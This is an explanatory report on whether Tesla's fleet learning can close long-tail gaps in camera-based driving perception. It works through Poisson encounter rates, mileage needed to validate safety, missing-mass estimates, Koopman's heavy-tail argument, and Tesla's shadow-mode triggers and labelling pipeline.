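# Whether fleet-scale data collection closes long-tail gaps in driving perception

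## Driver assistance, rare situations and the case for learning from a fleet

In the car industry, fleet learning means recording what customers' cars encounter on the road, sending some of those recordings to the maker and using them to retrain the cars' driver-assistance software. The fleet is all of one maker's customer cars that can record and send data in this way. Since 2015, Tesla has presented fleet learning as an advantage that its rivals lack. It argues that driving software fails mostly in unusual situations, that no team of engineers can list those situations in advance, and that a very large fleet in daily use will encounter them. By this reasoning, training the software on the recordings should make the failures go away.

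### What the car has to work out

Driving perception is the part of a driving system that uses sensor data to work out what is around the car and how it moves. Many developers combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and highly detailed maps. Tesla uses neither lidar nor such maps and relies mainly on eight cameras, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot* (2019).

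A camera image reaches the computer as a grid of about a million brightness values. Neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable connections, turn the grid into lane lines, other road users and their distances, traffic lights, signs and "drivable space", the area the car may enter. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of artificial intelligence, described this step to investors in April 2019, in a talk transcribed as *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk* episode, recorded that same spring, Musk called the result "vector space", a set of objects with properties but no pictures. Planning software then chooses a path through those objects, so it won't brake for a truck that perception has left out.

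Responsibility for such a mistake depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, numbers the levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, or driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed, but a human must watch the road and remains responsible. A Level 4 system drives without supervision inside set limits, such as one city, and a Level 5 system would do so anywhere. Tesla's products for private owners are Level 2, so an attentive driver corrects many errors before they cause crashes. A low crash rate may therefore reflect either good perception by the system or good supervision by the driver.

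Tesla has sold two such products. Autopilot, the older one, combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with steering that keeps the car in its lane. "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, also follows a route through city streets, stops at traffic lights and makes turns. They cover different roads and developed at different speeds, so a crash under Autopilot is not necessarily evidence about FSD. In January 2026 Tesla stopped putting Autopilot's lane-keeping into new cars, and by September 2026 an FSD subscription was the only package it offered.

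The sensors and software behind both names have changed several times. The largest software change came with FSD version 12, which Fortune (2024) described as the first to replace hand-written driving rules entirely with an end-to-end model. The model is a single neural network that turns camera images into driving actions, and it learns mostly by imitating human drivers.

| From | Sensors and computer | Driving software |
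|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Hardware 1: one forward camera, radar, 12 ultrasonic sensors, computer from the supplier Mobileye | Autopilot, from October 2015, with Mobileye's perception |
| October 2016 | Hardware 2: eight cameras, radar, 12 ultrasonic sensors, Nvidia computer | Tesla's own networks, at first with fewer features than the Mobileye cars |
| Spring 2019 | Hardware 3: eight cameras, radar, computer with Tesla's own chip | Larger networks; a test version of FSD for city streets from October 2020 |
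| May 2021 | Tesla omits radar from new Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America, and later omits the ultrasonic sensors too | Perception from cameras alone |
| January 2023 | Hardware 4: sharper cameras, faster computer | Initially the Hardware 3 software, on shrunken images |
| 2024 | No new generation | FSD version 12, end-to-end |

Recordings made with one row's sensors cannot always be used directly for the next. When Hardware 4 cars went on sale, Tesla had not yet trained on their sharper images, so it reduced the images to the older format. Version 13, in late 2024, was the first to use the full resolution. Karpathy told the investors in 2019 that distance readings from radar, which Tesla later removed, also served as automatic labels for training the camera networks.

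### The long tail

Engineers call the hard part of driving the long tail, meaning the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a real share of driving risk. The name comes from a graph of how often each situation occurs, ranked from most common to rarest. The curve drops steeply and then stays low for a long way.

A fire engine parked at an angle across a lane at night is one example. Fire engines, parked vehicles and darkness are all common, but this combination of object, pose, motion, road and lighting (a "configuration" from here on) is rare. Karpathy's examples included a car with a bicycle on its rear rack, which an early Tesla network reported as a car and a separate bicycle. He also showed a truck carrying a truck carrying a truck, and said he had not known such a thing existed.

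Configurations that are rare individually can be common in total. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 of them and a car meets each one once in 100 million miles. Hardly any driver will meet a particular one in a lifetime, but a car will meet one of them about every 10,000 miles on average, or roughly once a year.

The boundary between one configuration and the next is less clear, and much of the disagreement over fleet learning is about where it lies. A fire engine at 30 degrees to the lane and one at 60 degrees may be the same case for a network or two different ones. If training on the first also fixes the second, the tail is much shorter than a list of its members suggests; otherwise, each needs its own examples.

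Karpathy expected networks to need many examples because of how they are trained. A network begins with random connections, and training adjusts them slightly for each labelled image to make the right answer a little more probable, repeating this millions of times. A person can recognise a Japanese spaniel after seeing one picture, he said, while a network needs thousands, in different poses, light and backgrounds. An engineer also cannot simply tell the network which parts of an image matter. In his example, a network trained to detect lane lines on randomly chosen images, mostly of straight highway, drew a straight lane where a residential road curved. The remedy was many more labelled curves. He concluded that a training set has to cover the range of things a car might meet, and that millions of similar images are not enough.

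### How Tesla made the case, 2015 to 2019

Musk was already making the claim when Autopilot launched in October 2015. He told reporters, "When one car learns something, they all learn it," and called each driver an "expert trainer" for the system (Fortune, 2015). Mobileye supplied the perception system in those cars.

By May 2016, Tesla cars with Autopilot hardware had covered about 780 million miles since October 2014, roughly 100 million of them with Autopilot on, and were adding 2.26 million miles a day. Fortune (2016) reported these figures from a talk by Sterling Anderson, who then ran the Autopilot programme. Anderson said nothing could substitute for data from real driving.

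The best-known figure comes from Musk's (2016) *Master Plan, Part Deux*, published that July, which promised self-driving ten times safer than manual driving "via massive fleet learning". Musk expected worldwide regulatory approval to take about six billion miles and said the fleet was then learning from just over three million miles a day. At that rate, six billion miles would take about 2,000 days, or until early 2022, though a growing fleet would get there sooner. He also defended releasing a partial system early, arguing that Autopilot, used correctly, was already significantly safer than a person driving alone, so holding it back would be "morally reprehensible".

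The six billion miles were an estimate of what regulators would want to see, though people have often read the figure as the amount of data a network needs before it stops failing. The kind of miles being counted also changed. Three million miles a day fits Anderson's count for all equipped cars, most of whose miles were driven by hand. When Musk repeated the estimate during the FSD test programme, Teslarati's *Elon Musk still estimates 6 billion Tesla FSD miles* reported it as miles driven on FSD. By January 2026 his figure had risen to ten billion, according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026).

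In October 2016 Tesla began fitting every new car with what it called full self-driving hardware. It promised safety "substantially greater than that of a human driver" in a blog post quoted in Automotive Fleet's *Tesla Production Adds Self-Driving Hardware* (2016). The software was not ready, and Musk announced that it would first run in customer cars in shadow mode, without controlling them. Chapman's *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (2016) reported that the purpose was to log when the system might have avoided or caused an accident, until Tesla had enough data to persuade regulators. Shadow mode was then a way to measure safety, but by 2019 Karpathy was describing it as a source of training data. In his account, a new network makes predictions without acting on them, and Tesla collects the cases in which they turn out to be wrong.

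In a podcast interview that spring, Musk said that about 400,000 Teslas had the full set of sensors. He said he would be surprised if all other makers together had more than 5,000 such cars, "which means that we have 99% of all the data". Those figures do give Tesla about 99% of the cars, but they don't measure how many recordings reached Tesla or how many of them were useful.

At Autonomy Day on 22 April 2019, Karpathy told investors that a network needs a large, varied and real data set, and that the fleet supplies all three qualities. He said Tesla used simulation heavily, even for training, but that a simulator has trouble reproducing how people, animals and cars respond to one another at a construction site. Musk added that developers can simulate only what they already know about. For the bicycle on the rack, Karpathy's team asked the fleet for similar images, labelled the car and bicycle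 in each as a single car, and retrained the network. He called this procedure the data engine. The team finds a failure, collects and labels more examples like it, retrains the network, releases it, and repeats the process. Karpathy said this had fixed the bicycle problem, but gave no error rates from before or after.

Musk went much further on the same day, forecasting a system with all its features by the end of 2019, drivers free to look out of the window from about the second quarter of 2020, and robotaxis with nobody inside that same year (CleanTechnica, *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes*, 2019). In late 2026, the product that private owners can subscribe to still has "Supervised" in its name.

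### Closing the gaps or narrowing them faster

This history includes two claims about fleets. The strong claim is that a large enough fleet closes the gaps in perception, so that the remaining long tail matters little for safety. Musk's forecasts depend on the strong claim. The weak claim is that a fleet narrows the gaps faster than other methods, such as simulation or a small number of test cars with professional drivers.

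Karpathy ended his talk with something close to the weak claim. He said progress on rare events is "really just proportional to how often you encounter these situations", and that Tesla encountered them far more often than anyone else. If Tesla encounters overturned cars a hundred times as often as a competitor, it can gather the same number of examples in a hundredth of the time. We would still not know whether the retrained network will recognise the next overturned car, or how much risk comes from even rarer cases.

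The two claims also need different evidence. If one type of crash continues for years while the fleet grows and the software changes, that counts against the strong claim, but the weak claim could still be true, since a maker with fewer cars might have done worse. Testing the weak claim requires comparing developers, which is hard to do fairly when one company sells driver assistance and another runs driverless taxis. The strong claim also assumes that the sensors and computers already on the road are good enough and lack only training. Musk gave up part of that assumption in April 2026, when he said that Hardware 3 cars, the newest at the time of Autonomy Day, could not drive unsupervised.

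### The chain of conditions

For any single configuration, fleet learning removes the failure only if a series of steps all succeed. If there are six steps and each works four times in five, independently of the others, the whole series works about once in four attempts. Repetition helps, since the data engine gets another chance whenever a car meets the case again. It helps much less where the same step fails every time for the same reason. For the fire engine across the lane at night, the steps are these:

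1. Cars in the fleet must meet it, and often enough to supply the number of examples that training needs.
2. Something must notice that the moment matters. This is the job of a trigger, a rule or small classifier in the car that picks out moments to record. Most driving is of no use here: Musk has said that only about one mile in 10,000 helps to train FSD, as Teslarati's *Very little of Tesla FSD distance driven is actually useful for training* reported. At that rate six billion miles would yield 600,000 useful ones.
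3. The car must upload the recording, with enough video from before the event to show how the scene developed.
4. The recording needs a correct label. A human annotator can supply it, or the label can come from what happened next or from how the driver steered. Labels of that last kind are only as good as the driving, and Karpathy suggested that Tesla might want to imitate only its better drivers.
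5. The network must learn something that carries over to the next fire engine, at another angle, on another road and in different light.
6. Tesla must release the retrained network without doing harm elsewhere. A network that has become quicker to report an obstacle in the lane may also report one where there is only a shadow, and a car that brakes hard for a shadow on a highway invites a collision from behind.

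## How often a large fleet meets a rare situation

How often a fleet meets a rare situation depends on how far the fleet drives and on the average distance between occurrences. In May 2026, Tesla's customers were driving about 29 million miles a day with FSD engaged, according to Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack ‘Safe Unsupervised’ FSD*. At that rate, the fleet would drive about 10.6 billion miles a year and would meet a situation that occurs once in 100 million miles about 106 times a year, and one that occurs once in 10 billion miles about once a year.

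### Encounters as a Poisson process

These are averages, and the count in any one year will differ from them. The usual model for such counts is the Poisson process, which assumes that encounters happen independently and at a constant average rate per mile. If the expected number of encounters is λ, the probability of exactly k encounters is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, and the probability of none is e^(−λ). For the once-in-10-billion-mile configuration, λ is 1.06, so the fleet has a 35% chance of going a year without meeting it.

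| One occurrence per | Expected encounters a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million miles | 1,059 | nearly 100% |
| 100 million miles | 106 | nearly 100% |
| 1 billion miles | 10.6 | nearly 100% |
| 10 billion miles | 1.06 | 65% |
| 100 billion miles | 0.11 | 10% |

Karpathy said a network needs thousands of examples, so a single encounter is rarely enough. Even if every encounter produced a usable recording, which is far from true, the fleet would need about a year to gather 1,000 examples of a situation that occurs once every 10 million miles, and more than nine years for one that occurs once every 100 million miles.

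Miles driven by hand can add to these counts, since the cameras also work when FSD is off. If customers drove as far by hand as they do with FSD, the expected encounters in the table would double. The fleet would still encounter only a small part of what happens on the road. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, puts the distance Americans drive at nearly 3 trillion miles a year. A configuration that occurs once every 10 billion miles would therefore come up about 300 times a year.

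The Poisson assumptions also make the fleet's coverage look somewhat better than it is. The rate per mile depends on the road, and only about 37% of all FSD miles up to May 2026 were in cities. If that share holds, a situation that occurs once in 100 million city miles would turn up about 39 times a year. Encounters also cluster. When a fire engine blocks a lane of a busy road for an hour, forty Teslas may record it, all on the same road and in the same light. Clustering doesn't change the average number of encounters, but it reduces the number of different scenes.

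In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, for difficult scenes in broader categories such as construction zones, debris on the road and vehicles cutting in. Their automatic filter picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. At the same rate, a fleet driving 29 million miles a day would record nearly 9,000 miles of such scenes daily. A large fleet therefore collects plenty of unusual driving in general, but few examples of any one particular configuration. The Waymo data has a single category for "special vehicles", for instance, and most of its scenes will look nothing like a fire engine at an angle at night.

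### Finding cases and proving safety

People often use fleet mileage to argue that a system is safe, which requires a different calculation, based on the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n miles, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n per mile, because at a higher rate the chance of seeing none would be less than e^(−3), or about 5%. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, applied the rule to New York's taxis. The 13,437 cabs drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven critical crashes in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. To show that a driverless taxi had critical crashes no more often, a developer would need about 400 million miles without one, which is as far as all the city's cabs together drive in five months.

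By the same rule, a fleet must drive three times the average distance between occurrences of a configuration to have a 95% chance of meeting it at least once. For the configuration that occurs once in 10 billion miles, that is 30 billion miles, or nearly three years of driving at the May 2026 rate.

Kalra and Paddock made the best-known calculation of how many miles self-driving cars would have to travel to show convincingly that their death rate was no higher than the American rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. If there are no deaths in n miles, the confidence C that the cars meet this standard is 1 − R^n, where R is the probability of getting through one mile without a death at the 2013 rate. Setting C to 95% gives n = 275 million miles, the same answer as the rule of three.

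Real systems will have some fatal crashes, which increases the distance they must be driven in testing. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, a tester must observe about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. The table gives the report's results for 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, and the time Tesla's customers would need at 29 million miles a day. "80% power" means an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

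| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Miles | 100 test cars | 29 million miles a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than human drivers', if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years | 10 days |
| Death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 10 months |
| Death rate 20% below human drivers', with 80% power | 11 billion | about 500 years | 13 months |
| Death rate 5% below human drivers', with 80% power | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 years | 20 years |

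In his blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, Brad Templeton argues that Kalra and Paddock claimed only that road testing would not be enough by itself, although some commentators took their report to mean that nobody could ever test a self-driving car. He adds that a much safer car needs far fewer miles. A car with a tenth of the human death rate would have about a 74% chance of covering the 275 million miles without a death, compared with 5% for a car exactly as safe as human drivers.

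A fleet of Tesla's size solves most of the problem of how long it takes to collect enough miles, but its FSD miles are supervised, so the result does not carry over to the software driving without supervision. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, adds that every software update may invalidate earlier experience. At the May 2026 rate, a release used for two months collects at most 1.7 billion miles, too few to estimate its death rate to within 20%.

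Supervised miles are good for finding rare situations, because a camera records a fire engine whether or not the driver has to brake for it. A crash-free test record puts an upper limit on the total crash rate but doesn't identify the situations that would cause the next crash. A fleet may find hundreds of new situations a day without improving anyone's estimate of the death rate of unsupervised driving.

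### Estimating what the fleet has not met

The table of encounters works for configurations whose frequency we already know. But the long tail consists largely of configurations that nobody has thought to count, so the more useful quantity is the total probability of all configurations not yet recorded, which statisticians call the missing mass. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces work on it to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good, who studied it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

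The chance that the next event will be of an unseen type is about the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of events seen. Suppose a maker's log holds 10,000 unusual events, sorted into types, and 400 of those types appear exactly once. Then the next unusual event has about a 4% chance of being of a type the log does not contain.

The reason is that if one event is removed from the log, the remaining events lack its type only if that type appeared once. Checking each event against the rest in this way imitates 10,000 new arrivals, 400 of which are new types. The estimate is reasonably accurate whatever the frequencies of the types. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) put its worst-case expected squared error at about 0.6/n, which for 10,000 events means a typical error of 0.8 percentage points.

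The calculation assumes that future events come from the same distribution as the logged ones, but new kinds of vehicle and road layout keep appearing. Someone must also decide what counts as a type. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extended the estimate from unseen types to types with fewer than a chosen number of examples, and tried it on 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. The recordings fell into 14 types when sorted by activity alone, 44 when sensor tilt was added, and 78 when intensity of movement was added as well. The total probability of types with few examples rose with each addition.

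With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in types with fewer than five examples, and the authors found a similar figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. These results don't establish a general law, since any small set of records will have few examples of each type if it is divided finely enough. A fleet's coverage therefore has no single value, because it depends on how finely one divides driving situations into types.

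### How quickly more miles shrink the unseen share

For a given division of situations into types, the effect of more data depends on how fast frequencies fall from common types to rare ones. A standard assumption is a power law, in which the frequency of the k-th most common type is proportional to k^(−s), with s greater than 1. A small s means a heavy tail, with much of the probability in rare types.

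After N events, the log will contain most types with a frequency above 1/N, since each is expected to occur more than once. Under the power law, these are roughly the N^(1/s) most common types. The unseen share is the total frequency of the types beyond that rank. The sum of k^(−s) from rank K onwards is roughly K^(1−s), so setting K to N^(1/s) gives an unseen share of roughly N^(−(1−1/s)).

| s | Ten times the data divides the unseen share by | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
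|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 2.2 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 64 times | 1,000,000 times |

When s = 2, the unseen share falls steadily as the fleet grows. But for s = 1.2, a maker starting from 10 billion miles would need a million times as many miles to cut that share tenfold, which is more than 3,000 years of all driving in the United States.

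The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share is the number of types seen once divided by N, and it leads to the same formula. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* shows that under a power law the number of types seen once grows as N^(1/s). These types also make up a fraction 1/s of all types seen, which is half for s = 2 and 83% for s = 1.2, so a maker could estimate s from its own log.

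Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derives the same exponent for the error of a learner that classifies an item correctly only if it has seen that item before, so that its error equals the unseen share. His simulations matched the formula closely, and he also tested it on the words of a book. These tests don't establish the value of s for driving, which may not be constant along the tail. If the number of types is finite, the unseen share will eventually fall faster than the power law. The formula also weights types only by frequency, so a harmless situation counts as much as an equally rare deadly one.

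### Combinations, and why a network may not need them all

The number of types of situation grows quickly because the options for each property of a scene multiply. For example, 200 kinds of object, 12 orientations, 5 kinds of lighting, 20 road layouts and 6 kinds of motion give 1.44 million configurations. If a car met one of them every 10,000 miles, Tesla's customers would have about 1.06 million such encounters a year with FSD on. Nearly half of the configurations would still be unseen after a year if all were equally common. Real frequencies are very unequal, which would leave even more unseen.

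The same properties look well covered when counted separately. The lists have 243 entries altogether, and in that year the fleet would meet each kind of object about 5,300 times and each orientation about 88,000 times. A network that had learned what fire engines look like, how objects change as they turn and how darkness changes an image might recognise the fire engine across the lane at night even if the fleet had never recorded that exact combination. Whether networks do this has to be tested by experiment, but these counts show that it greatly affects how much data the fleet would need.

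*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) compares Hutter's model with one in which every example is built from a hierarchy of reusable rules. A learner in the second model can infer the rules and apply them to new combinations. Its error stays high until it has enough training data to do this, then drops steeply. Tests with image-recognition networks confirmed this S-shaped curve. If driving perception is like the second model, fleet data could bring sudden improvement even on configurations that no car has met, but if it is closer to Hutter's model, the fleet has to record each type of situation.

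Some combinations also can't be understood from their parts alone. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car has to stay until the worker turns the sign round. The training data will include signs, poles and people many times, but the right action depends on how they relate, so a network that handles each of them well can still get this wrong.

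### Koopman's heavy tail

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrated the concern about rare types with a numerical example in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a 2018 talk at a NASA workshop. In his example, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, testing reveals each kind about ten times and the developer may fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles, the car is just as dangerous at the start, but testing reveals only 1% of the kinds. Fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

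By May 2026, Tesla's customers had driven 10 billion miles with FSD, ten times Koopman's test distance. In the example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, a fleet would meet almost 10% of them over that distance, and fixing each one perfectly would increase the distance between surprises to 1.1 million miles. Driving 100 billion miles would take more than nine years at the May 2026 rate. By then the fleet would have met 63% of the kinds, and the distance between surprises would be about 2.7 million miles. A large fleet can therefore make progress on the long tail where Koopman's tester failed, but only slowly, and only if one sighting is enough for a fix.

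The forum essay *What’s Hard About Long Tails?* goes further and concludes that iterative improvement cannot handle long tails. That is too strong as a general claim, because the result depends on the shape of the tail. Koopman was more careful. He put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide titled "The Real World", and in his post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) he wrote only that such a distribution "could" defeat a process of driving, failing and fixing.

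The example treats every surprise as a separate fault with a separate fix, and the most important objection is that a system can generalise from one surprise to others. If 100,000 kinds of surprise have only 500 underlying causes, each cause appears once every 500 million miles, and a billion miles will reveal most of them. Developers rely on something like this. Tech Brew (2026) quotes one as saying that rote memorisation takes hundreds of millions of miles, whereas a system that can reason about how people behave needs much less data.

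Developers can also simulate rare events before encountering them on the road. Waymo (2026) agrees that finding every edge case on the road is impossible, and uses simulation to discover and test some of the rarest. It reports driving millions of miles a week on roads and tens of billions in simulation. Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation tests only what somebody has thought of. Software that automatically varies scenes weakens this objection because it can produce combinations that no engineer listed, but it can use only the objects and behaviour that the simulator contains.

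By 2026 Koopman had shifted his focus from catching every case to catching enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable. He thought this was "easily a decade away", if possible at all. Driverless-taxi companies have remote staff who help when a car meets a case it cannot handle. This does not require a complete list of rare cases, but the car has to detect when it needs help, and Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in these situations.

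### The curse of rarity

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (*Nature Communications*, 2024), Henry Liu and Shuo Feng argue that safety-critical events would be hard to learn even if there were few kinds of them, because almost all driving data contain nothing about them. In their view, the shape of the tail is therefore not essential to the difficulty. Learning gets harder as cars become safer, because they produce fewer failures to learn from.

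The argument concerns how networks train. At each step, the training software takes a batch of examples, works out from each one how the network's connections should change, and applies the average change, called the gradient. If one example in a million shows a critical event, only about one in 1,000 batches of 1,000 examples will include such an event. The other batches provide no information about it.

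Liu and Feng's theorem compares this ordinary gradient with one that uses only the critical examples. If ordinary examples contribute zero to the gradient on average, and the squared size of an example's contribution is unrelated to whether it is critical, then both methods give the same gradient on average. However, the ordinary gradient has a variance at least 1/p times as large, where p is the share of critical examples. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential because they define rarity as the number of powers of ten in 1/p, but the growth is proportional to 1/p itself.

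It is less certain how far the theorem applies to perception. Early in training, ordinary images contribute a lot because the network is still learning what roads and trucks look like. Later they contribute little, but by then the critical examples produce much larger corrections than the rest, so the second condition fails. Liu and Feng say that neither condition has to hold strictly. Their most detailed example is a different task, in which a model learns to steer simulated traffic to create dangerous situations for a car under test.

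They also say that in perception, ordinary examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data handle ratios below about a thousand to one.

One alternative to collecting more data is to train models that generalise better. Liu and Feng point out that people learn to drive in under 100 hours, so in principle huge amounts of task-specific data are unnecessary. The evidence so far is encouraging but modest. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested driving models on rare scenes such as accidents and road closures. The best model that writes out its reasoning before acting averaged 5.06, compared with 3.52 for the best standard end-to-end model. Scores between 3 and 5 correspond to faults such as ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed,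 and one reasoning model did worse than both standard ones. The test measured planning, which Wagner and colleagues consider a harder remaining problem than perception.

Another way to deal with rare situations is to concentrate on the rare data, as Liu and Feng's group did for safety testing. The University of Michigan (2023) reported that the group made testing thousands of times faster by training simulated traffic only on the critical moments. The method makes dangerous encounters more frequent in testing, but it cannot show a camera-based perception network an object that nobody has recorded or modelled.

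A fleet can do something similar with real recordings. The ratio on the road is a million to one, but a maker can choose a different ratio for its training set. Including a thousand clips of fire engines in a set of a million clips lowers it to about a thousand to one, near the limit of what existing methods can handle. Selection therefore addresses much of the curse of rarity for configurations that the fleet meets often enough, but it doesn't help with the kinds of surprise in Koopman's example that no car has yet met. It also requires software that can pick out the right moments among millions of ordinary ones. Liu and Feng call this challenging, and note that Tesla proposed shadow mode for the task without publishing details.

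## How shadow mode, triggers and labelling turn driving into training data

Tesla's customers drive far more than the company could store. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI team, estimates that the fleet could produce roughly 500 years of driving every day, most of it uneventful. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) says that collecting all of it and filtering it afterwards would be a "tremendous waste of resources". Tesla therefore decides in advance what counts as interesting, and its cars send back only that footage.

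### Checking silent predictions

Tesla can check the predictions of a network in shadow mode against what the driver did or what the cameras recorded a few seconds later.

Later video works well for labelling cut-ins, in which a car from the next lane moves into the lane ahead. Tesla sent its cars a query, and each car uploaded a clip of about ten seconds when another vehicle moved into its lane. The end of each clip shows which car moved over, so software can mark that car in the earlier frames as about to cut in, and nobody has to label the clips by hand. A network trained on many of these clips learns the signs that precede the move, such as a turn signal or a slight drift. Tesla ran the predictor in shadow mode and looked for its mistakes, then switched it on in customers' cars around January 2019, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019).

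Cut-ins are an easy case for this method because they are common and the outcome is clear within seconds. A stationary fire engine does nothing that would reveal the correct label, although it gets larger in the image as the car approaches.

The other check compares the software with the driver. While a customer drives by hand, the software continues to work out what it would have done, and if the driver does something else, the car may save the moment for Tesla. Touretzky (2022) described this in *notes from Tesla's AI Day*, based on the company's presentation that year. CleanTechnica reported Musk saying in 2019 that the network was watching and learning both when Autopilot was on and when it was off. "Learning" is a loose word here, since the network's connections do not change in the car. The car collects material that Tesla uses to train the next network on its own computers.

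### How a trigger finds a tyre on the road

Some triggers are simple rules, such as one that fires when the driver and the software disagree. Others are small classifiers that each look for one particular thing. The most detailed public description of these classifiers is a patent that Tesla applied for in 2019 and received in Europe in 2025, with Karpathy as the inventor. A patent describes what an invention may do, so Tesla's cars may not work exactly this way.

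One of the examples in Karpathy (2025), in *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, is a tyre lying on the road. Engineers start with a limited set of tyre pictures, somewhere between 100 and 1,000, and run them through the driving network together with pictures that contain no tyre. They ignore the network's final output and take the numbers from one of its inner layers, for instance the second to last. They then train a small classifier to separate the two groups of pictures using those numbers. In its simplest form the classifier computes a score

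s = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b,

where the f's are the numbers from the inner layer, the w's are weights found in training and b is a constant. The car saves the images if s is above a threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.7 on a scale that ends at 1. This takes little extra computing, because the driving network has already produced the f's.

Tesla can send a new classifier to its cars over the air without replacing the driving software. Karpathy's patent gives the example of a trigger for cobblestone roads that starts gathering images within minutes. The cars upload them by Wi-Fi or mobile network, along with details such as speed, steering angle, location and time of day. People then discard the images that don't show the object.

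This can be very productive for common objects. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, Tesla trained a detector for partly hidden stop signs on images it already had, and the fleet sent back tens of thousands more.

The patent also describes several limits. A trigger may allow at most one upload every 30 minutes, and only after 20 minutes of driving. This avoids duplicates, but a car that has just uploaded a false alarm could pass a real tyre ten minutes later without recording it. A car may hold 50 to 100 classifiers but run only 20 to 40 of them at a time. Since each classifier is trained on few examples, it may also miss the object from an unfamiliar angle. As a remedy, Karpathy proposes that once enough cars have reported something from one place, the server sends a request to other cars nearby to upload their images whatever the classifier score. This helps when many cars pass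 the same tyre, but not when only one does.

The classifier works only with numbers that the driving network produces. If that network's training never required it to distinguish an overturned trailer from a pale stretch of sky, the numbers for the two may be nearly the same, and no choice of classifier weights will separate them. Triggers of this kind could therefore be weakest for the objects that the driving network handles worst.

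People do more of the work in the example of a bicycle carried on a car. Arrow's *Autonomous vehicle training & Tesla's data engine explained*, a secondary account, describes how Tesla's staff first checked that the disagreement did not come from poor driving by the human. They then sorted the scenes found by a search of the fleet into four groups: ordinary bicycles, bicycles mounted behind a car, bicycles on the roof, and none of these. The retrained network then ran in shadow mode again so that Tesla could collect its next batch of mistakes. Karpathy's patent adds another variant, a bicycle in the front rack of a city bus, which the same search might or might not find.

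### Labels from people and from hindsight

Karpathy gave the fullest figures for the loop in a June 2021 talk at the computer-vision conference CVPR. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21* (2021) reported that the fleet was running 221 triggers and that the training set for Tesla's new camera-only network held a million ten-second clips with six billion labelled objects, or 1.5 petabytes of data. The team built the set over seven rounds of shadow mode. In each round, they retrained the network, adjusted the triggers and turned the network's errors into tests.

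These figures are old, but they show the rough proportions. A million ten-second clips make about 2,800 hours of video, while 500 years of driving a day is 4.4 million hours, so the 2021 set would amount to less than a thousandth of what the fleet can now produce in one day. The clips averaged about 6,000 labels each, presumably because the count includes the same car again in every frame.

Six billion labels were too many to produce by hand. Even at one second per label, they would have occupied more than 800 people for a full working year. Tesla employed labellers in the United States, but they could not keep up with the data the networks needed, Elluswamy said in a talk covered by CleanTechnica's *How Tesla's Autopilot Team Refines an Unfathomable Amount of Data* (2021). In the 2021 set, some labels still came from radar, and others came from very large networks on Tesla's own computers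 and were then cleaned up by people.

These offline networks can do better than the one in the car because they have more computing power and can use the whole clip, including what happens later. CleanTechnica's *Observations on Tesla's AI Day* (2021) describes clips of 45 to 60 seconds in which a vehicle passes in front of a pedestrian. The software tracks the pedestrian before and after, so it can label their position in the frames where the vehicle hides them. Similarly, software can identify a fire engine at 20 metres and carry the label back to earlier frames, where it was a blur at 200 metres. But if the offline network fails to recognise the object even at 20 metres, the training set will contain no label for it unless a person notices.

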